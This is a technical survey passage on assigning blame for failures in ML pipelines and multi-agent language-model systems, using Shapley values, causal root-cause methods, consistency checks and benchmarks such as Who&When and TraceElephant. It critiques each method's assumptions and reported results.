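Suppose the earlier model calculates h = 2x₁ + x₂ and the later one returns ReLU(h − 2). As both features go from 0 to 1, h rises from 0 to 3 and the final output rises from 0 to 1. h is the later model's only input, so it receives all the credit for that rise. The credit is then divided in proportion to each feature's contribution to h, so x₁, which contributes 2 of the 3 units, receives 2/3 and x₂ receives 1/3. The exact Shapley values for the whole chain are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 unless both features are present. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, acknowledge that dividing a nonlinear effect in proportion is an approximation. It is fast, and the shares still add up to the total.

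The method also works when different companies own the models. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues simulated a bank whose model used a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. An explanation of the bank's model alone shows only that the two scores matter. With DeepSHAP, the bank sends each company the attribution for its score, and the company divides it among the original features without revealing its model. All three have to use the same baselines. In the simulation, the credit score depended heavily on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on payments.

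DeepSHAP traces influence to its source, but it doesn't test whether either score was right. Suppose the credit model wrongly gives a safe applicant the same score that it correctly gives a risky one. If the applicants' other details match, the bank's model receives identical inputs, so DeepSHAP gives the credit score the same attribution both times. The totals don't locate the error either, because in a straight chain the attributions at every stage add up to the same change in output, wherever the error entered.

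Explaining the model's loss (its error on a case with a known answer) instead of its output takes the correct answer into account. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health survey data, then changed people's weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The loss attributions for weight clearly revealed the problem among people who died, but not among survivors. The model treated a high weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its correct predictions for survivors more confident. Loss attributions can therefore miss a fault in cases where it improves the model's predictions.

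### The repair game

A more direct approach scores modules by how much repairing them would help. For one failed case, let v(S) be 1 if the system gives the right answer when the modules in S are repaired, and 0 if it still fails. The Shapley values then divide the credit for a full repair among the modules. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a game of this kind, in which the value of a set of interventions is how much it raises the likelihood of correcting the failure.

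Here, repairing a module has to mean making it respond correctly to the input it actually receives. If it meant replacing the module's output with the ideal output, repairing the last module would fix every failure, and a module could be blamed for an error made by an earlier one. Under the first definition, repairing the language model does not fix the failure on the photograph with the umbrella. If repairing the detector is enough to fix it, the detector has a Shapley value of 1.

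The scores are harder to use when two modules are faulty. Suppose module A reads the amount on an invoice and module B converts it to another currency. If A misreads the amount and B uses the wrong exchange rate, the result will normally stay wrong until someone repairs both. Suppose instead that A enters an invoice twice and B, which should remove duplicates, misses the copy. In that case, repairing either module corrects the result.

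| Modules repaired | Both repairs needed | Either repair enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

As with the alarms in the section on Shapley values, the two cases have the same scores but call for different actions. If an engineer has time for only one repair, it will fix the duplicate completely but do nothing for the misread invoice. The difference v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) distinguishes the cases, since it is 1 when both repairs are needed and −1 when either is enough. An engineer therefore needs to see the results of the individual repairs as well as the Shapley values.

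Nushi and colleagues measured such results by paying people online to do the modules' work. To repair the language model, for example, workers removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense. Like the language model, they did not see the picture. The researchers then ran the rest of the system and asked other workers to judge the captions for 1,000 images.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Gain (points) |
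|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best module to improve. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, but the modules may still not fail independently, because images that need two repairs can offset images for which either is enough. Correcting only the detector's list of activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, partly because the language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

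Computing Shapley values would also require the results for each pair of repairs. The full set of human repairs and evaluations cost $1,850. The results show what nearly perfect modules would achieve, so real improvements would probably produce smaller gains.

### Using a causal model instead of repairs

When nobody can repair a module and rerun the system, a causal model can estimate how the repair would have changed the outcome. The anomaly method of Janzing and colleagues, introduced in the first section, scores each part by how surprising its value is given its inputs. In the 2022 version, the researchers ask whether the outcome would still have been so extreme if a part had behaved normally. They measure extremeness as −log P, where P is the probability of an outcome at least as extreme in normal operation. To find a part's contribution, they replace the variation its inputs don't explain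 with random draws from normal operation and recalculate the probability. They average the results over every order in which the parts' variation can be replaced.

In a hypothetical example, a shopping website responds very slowly to one customer. Its web service relies on a shipping service and a buying service, which both rely on a database. All four are slow for this customer. The method attributes 58% of the anomaly to the web service, 40% to the database and 1% each to the shipping and buying services, which are slow mainly because the database is.

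For example, suppose a failure happens exactly when demand is high, which occurs one day in 10, and a backup server is down, which occurs one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, the failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The causal method assigns log 1,000 to the backup and log 10 to demand, or 75% and 25% of the total. A repair game would assign 1/2 to each, because preventing either would have prevented the failure. The causal method gives more blame to the rarer event, which is often sensible, but it may give little blame to a bug that is present every day, because the bug looks normal.

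The method needs a causal graph, equations for how each part depends on its inputs, and a way to recover the unexplained variation from the observed values. Engineers usually know how the parts of a pipeline are connected, which helps them draw the graph. But the causal arrows may point in the opposite direction to the requests. On the website, for example, the web service sends requests to the database, so delays in the database slow down the web service.

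Other requirements are harder to meet. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the method assumes the anomaly didn't start in a connection between parts, and extends the method to anomalies that did. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, note that engineers often have only one or a few observations of a failure, which severely limits most methods. The simulations in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) suggest that Shapley values can miss the root cause when its disturbance is smaller than the ordinary noise.

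### Explaining a drop in performance

A system can also get worse gradually, either because a module has changed or because its inputs have. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) uses Shapley values to separate the two effects. Suppose the old version of a module doubled its input and the new version triples it, while the input rises from 3 to 5. The output then rises from 6 to 15. Changing the version adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. Changing the input adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 5. Engineers can measure all four outputs directly by running both versions on both inputs. The shares don't show whether the new version is faulty, since tripling may be correct.

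The same reasoning applies to averages over many cases. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a service's overall success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% although both of its data centres improve, so an engineer looking for one that had got worse would find none. One goes from 40 successes in 50 requests to 45 in 50, and the other from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100. The overall change divides into +7.6 percentage points from the better success rates and −12.4 from the shift of requests towards the weaker data centre. This calculation needs no causal graph, but it can't explain why the requests moved.

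Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use a causal graph to divide the process that generates the data into separate mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. To explain a change in the data, they replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time and in every order. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this to a model's average error, so a shift that doesn't affect the error isn't counted as a cause. To estimate the error when only some mechanisms have changed, they give more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. Their method requires a known graph with every variable observed, and the new data must not contain kinds of cases that were absent from the old data.

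The direction of the arrows matters even when the drop in performance is identical. Suppose a model predicts Y as half of X, and the averages of both rise from 0 to 2. All the blame should go to X if X causes Y and only the mechanism for X has changed, but to Y if Y causes X and only the mechanism for Y has changed. The model's average squared error rises by 1 in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by the error alone. If the arrow points the wrong way, the method can divide the blame between two mechanisms when only one has changed.

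Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on hospitals in the Midwest of the United States, after removing some older patients to create a known shift, and tested it on hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is better evidence than the attribution alone, because it shows that acting on the attribution helped. But the fault was in the training data, not in the age of the southern patients. The method can attribute error to a mechanism simply because that mechanism differs from what the model learned.

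### Consistency checks and execution traces

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests a system's modules without Shapley values or causal graphs. It runs the system on an ordinary input and on an altered copy, such as the same photograph with artificial fog, and records which modules ran and what each one returned. It then checks properties that should survive the alteration. An object detector should find no new objects in the foggy picture, and the objects it still finds should keep their labels and almost the same positions. A classifier should return the same label. A run counts as a system failure if any module fails its checks.

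A module's failure contribution is the proportion of system failures in which the module failed its own checks. The algorithm also counts cases where a module ran on only one of the two inputs. A module's attribution score is its failure contribution divided by the sum of all modules' contributions.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds signs and signals, then calls one of five classifiers to read them. Only two of the classifiers ran in the test. The table shows the scores for four of the ten types of image corruption:

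| Corruption | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The detector scored highest for all ten corruptions. The scores for each corruption should add up to 1 by SETA's definition, but they don't, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. The test also contained no planted fault, so it couldn't show whether SETA would find one.

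In a check against known results, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers that worked side by side to within about two percentage points. But it identified a custom network as the worst, though VGG16's true accuracy was slightly lower (79.84%, against the custom network's 80.00%).

The main weakness is that a failure contribution counts failures that occur together without showing which caused which. Suppose that in 100 system failures, the detector alone fails 40 times, a sign classifier alone fails 10 times, and both fail 50 times. Their failure contributions are 0.9 and 0.6, and their attribution scores are 0.6 and 0.4. These scores are the same whether the classifier failed those 50 times only because the detector had cropped the sign badly or would have misread the sign anyway. Repairing the detector would prevent 90 of the failures in the first case but only 40 in the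 second.

Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational, but argue that the scores could approximate causal ones if the checks were sound, meaning that a module fails only when it has made a mistake, and complete, meaning that every mistake causes a failure. Consistency checks are usually neither. A classifier that is working properly can fail because it receives a bad crop, so the check is unsound. A detector passes if it misses the same signal in both clear weather and fog, so the check is incomplete. The detector may also pass despite a small error in a sign's position that makes the classifier fail, and the fault is then attributed to the classifier.

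If sound and complete checks evaluated each module on the input it received, a bad crop would count as a failure of the detector alone. Without such checks, an engineer can use the recorded traces to crop the foggy picture at the position the detector found in the clear one, then run the classifier again. This would test whether the detector's crop had caused the classifier's error.

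## Assigning blame among AI agents

In a fixed pipeline, an engineer can correct one module's output, rerun the rest and see what changes. This is harder with agents built on language models. An agent repeatedly chooses its next action, such as searching the web, running code or messaging another agent, and bases each choice on what has happened so far. In a team, one agent might plan the work, another look things up and another write the answer.

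Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a team of agents can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence of whether a repair worked. Even with ten runs, the estimated success rate of a team that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 16 percentage points. An agent may also make a mistake on its second turn and correct it on its fifth, so a diagnosis has to name a step as well as an agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through later exchanges until the original cause is hard to see.

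Removing an agent also changes what the others do. Without the search agent, the planner might ask the coding agent to download the pages. The result then shows how well the team adapts, which may differ from what the search agent contributed to the original run.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate Shapley values despite this. To simulate a team without one agent, a program replays the original run up to that agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, with their random seeds fixed, while the absent agent returns a default output or nothing. A team of five has 32 possible subsets, so running each ten times would take 320 runs. Yang and colleagues use Shapley values only for successful runs. A failed run scores zero, which leaves no reward to divide, so for failures they look for the first error.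 The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

### Axioms for blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines the total blame as the expected reward from the best possible joint behaviour minus the expected reward from the team's actual behaviour. For any group of agents, it calculates how much the expected reward would rise if the group behaved as well as it could while the other agents behaved as before. This resembles the repair game in the previous section, but "best" behaviour here can differ from correct behaviour, because the best response to another agent's bug may be to work around it.

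Four of their axioms carry over from the section on Shapley values: efficiency (the blame adds up to the whole shortfall), symmetry, invariance (the null-player axiom) and contribution monotonicity (SHAP's consistency property). They also consider these, among others:

- Validity: the blame never adds up to more than the shortfall.
- Rationality: no group receives more blame than the improvement it could make by itself.
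- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its behaviour and the team does as well or better, with the other agents unchanged, its blame must not rise.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. It also satisfies validity and invariance, but not rationality or performance monotonicity.

Giving up rationality is easy to defend. If a result improves only when two agents both change, rationality gives each of them zero blame, because neither can improve it alone. Nobody is then blamed for a shortfall that the two could fix together. The Shapley value gives each of them half the blame.

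The failure of performance monotonicity is more troubling. Suppose a research agent supplies figures to a writing agent, which can either trust them or spend time rechecking them. The team's reward is:

| | Figures right | Figures wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writer trusts | 10 | 0 |
| Writer rechecks | 6 | 2 |

The figures are wrong. If the writer rechecks them instead of trusting them, the reward rises from 0 to 2, but its Shapley blame rises too:

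| Method | Writer's blame if it trusts | Writer's blame if it rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 0 |
| Average participation | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The Shapley value also includes the case where the researcher has been repaired, in which the writer's rechecking wastes 4 points. It therefore assigns blame to the writer for a precaution that was right in the circumstances.

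Marginal contribution, which blames each agent for the improvement it could make alone, avoids this, but it assigns 12 points of blame for a shortfall of 10 if the writer trusts the figures. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce average participation, which shares each group's possible improvement equally among the members who contribute to it and averages over all groups. This method never assigns more blame in total than the shortfall, but it leaves part of the shortfall unexplained and guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity. They also prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together.

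They also require that an agent should not receive more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. In their simulations, Shapley values calculated from a single estimate of the agents' behaviour typically overstated an agent's blame, and did so more as the uncertainty grew. A cautious version avoided this by assigning less blame overall.

These calculations require the best possible behaviour for every group of agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues could compute this for a small grid and a ten-node graph. No comparable calculation exists for a team of language models browsing the web, so researchers mostly rely on people to judge which step went wrong.

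### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. One of the systems was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. An algorithm assembled the others for particular tasks.

Each annotation names the decisive error, a mistake by one agent at one step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. Under this definition, correcting a mistake leaves everything before it unchanged and adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even a harmless early mistake decisive, because correcting it would also correct every later one. In practice, the three expert annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, which is partly a matter of judgement. They spent 84 hours on the task and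 were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial annotations, which they settled by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to find the decisive error in three ways. "All at once" gives it the whole log. "Step by step" shows it one more step at a time until it reports a mistake. "Binary search" asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o also knew the right answer to the team's task:

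| Procedure | Agent: generated teams | Agent: Magentic-One | Step: generated teams | Step: Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log ("all at once") was best for naming the agent but worse than chance for naming the step in the generated teams. Using "all at once" to choose the agent and "step by step" to search its turns raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, averaged over tests with and without the right answer. The combination used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for "all at once" alone. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures had step accuracy near zero.

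The results were more useful in aggregate. Many of the individual diagnoses were wrong, but all three procedures correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, which could help a developer decide where to start.

### Fuller records and newer methods

Part of the difficulty comes from missing evidence. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this made at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete records and a working copy of each system. Using an agent that searches the record, they measured how much the extra evidence helps:

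| Evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Early errors remained hard to find. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, but step accuracy was only 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the failure steps, compared with 52% when it was in the last third.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given each agent's role. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it. Who&When would blame the researcher, since correcting the invented fact would have saved the task. TraceElephant would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Each answer follows from its benchmark's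 definition, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. A developer may need to repair both agents.

These scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that starts with the type of error instead of the agent. The system asks a language model about each error on a list, such as departing from the task's requirements, and whether the whole record supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. It asks which agent was responsible only if the record supports the error. This helps with coordination failures that no single agent's messages reveal. Qiao and colleagues report that the system outperformed earlier methods on Who&When and on Aegis-Bench, a benchmark that also labels the type of error.

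### Multiplying a Shapley value by a repair

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine Shapley values with simulated repairs. Their score for an agent is:

score = Shapley value × (simulated outcome if the agent performs normally − actual outcome)

An agent scores only if its simulated repair makes the task succeed. The bracketed term is the gain from repairing that agent, and the Shapley value measures the agent's importance to the system.

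It is not obvious why an agent's importance, measured by its Shapley value, should count again once the gain from repairing the agent is known. If outcomes are either success or failure, every successful repair has a gain of 1, so the Shapley value alone decides the ranking. Suppose a minor agent makes a mistake that a better plan would have avoided. Repairing either the minor agent or the planner would make the task succeed, but if their Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.5, the planner gets more than twice the blame.

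Ma and colleagues tested what each part adds by removing it. These are the results on Who&When's generated teams, with Zhang and colleagues' simplest procedure for comparison:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.5% | 36.2% |
| Without Shapley values | 42.1% | 24.5% |
| Without simulated repairs | 45.6% | 30.4% |
| Without reversed causal arrows | 40.7% | 28.1% |
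| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |

Removing the Shapley values lowered agent accuracy by 6.4 points and step accuracy by 11.7. The method uses Shapley values to choose the agent, but even the full method named the right agent less often than GPT-4o did by reading the whole log. The formula for ranking steps contains no Shapley value, so the larger drop in step accuracy must be indirect. The experiment doesn't show that Shapley's axioms matter, since a cruder measure of importance, such as how often an agent acts, might have helped as much.

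The numbers are uncertain too. Ma and colleagues tested on 10% of the data, about 18 cases across both kinds of system. If the table uses only the generated teams among these cases, a drop of 6.4 points amounts to less than one case. Their figures for the simpler procedures match those that Zhang and colleagues published for the full dataset, so the full method and the simpler procedures may not have been tested on the same cases. On Magentic-One, the full method's step accuracy was 18.2%, half the headline figure.

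A repair experiment gives better evidence that the diagnoses are useful. On 50 failed runs, repairs guided by the method brought the success rate to 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without repair and 18.3% with random changes. Crediting the Shapley values for this improvement would require a comparison with repairs guided by a simpler diagnosis.

### Which way the causal arrows point

Ma and colleagues also argue that causes run in the opposite direction to data, so they reverse every arrow in the record of which agent sent information to which. Their own example contradicts this. In it, agent A collects data and sends them to agent B, whose analysis fails because the data are incomplete. The effect of the error went from A to B, the same direction as the data. Reversing the arrow would make B's performance a cause of A's.

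A correction test gives the same answer. Completing A's data can change B's analysis, but correcting B's analysis can't change the data A has already sent. If B later sends A feedback, that is a new step with its own arrow, also pointing forward in time.

The confusion may come from requests, which can travel in the opposite direction to cause and effect, as they did on the shopping website in the previous section. The data returned still travel in the same direction as their effects.

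Reversed arrows can still help a program search backwards from a visible failure to its source. This could explain why agent accuracy fell by 7.8 points without them, but it doesn't make the arrows causal.

### SHAP and LIME compared with reading the record

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare feature attribution with trace-based diagnosis, which looks for mistakes in the record of an agent's actions. They first used SHAP and LIME to explain classifiers of job advertisements. For the simpler classifier, feature rankings were fairly stable when the text changed slightly (rank correlation 0.86).

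The agent analysis used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each record and flagged six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of a booking. On the airline tasks, it flagged poor state tracking in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes. These percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. On the web tasks, wrong tool choices appeared only in failures, but only two tasks succeeded, so this could easily be chance.

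Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six flags, and applied SHAP to it. Departures from the user's intent ranked first, poor state tracking second, and incorrect tool use a close third. GPT-5 had flagged incorrect tool use more often in successes (45.2%) than in failures (31.6%). The ranking is based on the average absolute size of the attributions, so a high rank doesn't mean a problem makes failure more likely.

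The experiment applied SHAP to a small model of GPT-5's flags, not to the agents themselves, and used LIME only on the job classifier. It supports the conclusion that a ranking of problem types can't locate the mistake in a particular run. It doesn't show that the flags can, because there were no known fault locations to check them against. Who&When and TraceElephant do have known fault locations, and on them even the better readings of the record usually missed the faulty step.

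### Credit among planning, tools and memory

Shapley values can also divide credit within one agent. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from experience how to use its memory, tested on managing a portfolio of ten stocks. In the standard version, the planner and tools stay fixed, and the result of each episode serves directly as the reward for how the agent used its memory.

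They compared this with a credit score for the planner, tools and memory. Half of the score was a Shapley value, calculated from all eight combinations of the three modules. The other half came from replacing each module with a default and checking its record in the episode. They measured outcomes with the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary. The ratio averaged 2.13 over five runs with the standard reward and 1.04 with the mixed credit score. It was 1.49 when a language model helped assign the credit.

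The paper's appendix instead reports −0.07 for the mixed score after the researchers fixed bugs in the credit system, so the size of the loss is unclear. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the Shapley part. Xu and colleagues suggest that detailed credit scores add more error than information when results are noisy. The same problem applies to diagnosis, since a precise division of credit for one lucky or unlucky result can be mostly noise.

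A standard run costs about $2.80 in language model calls. Shapley credit requires additional evaluations because the program needs outcomes for all eight combinations each time it updates the credit, and in this experiment the result was worse.
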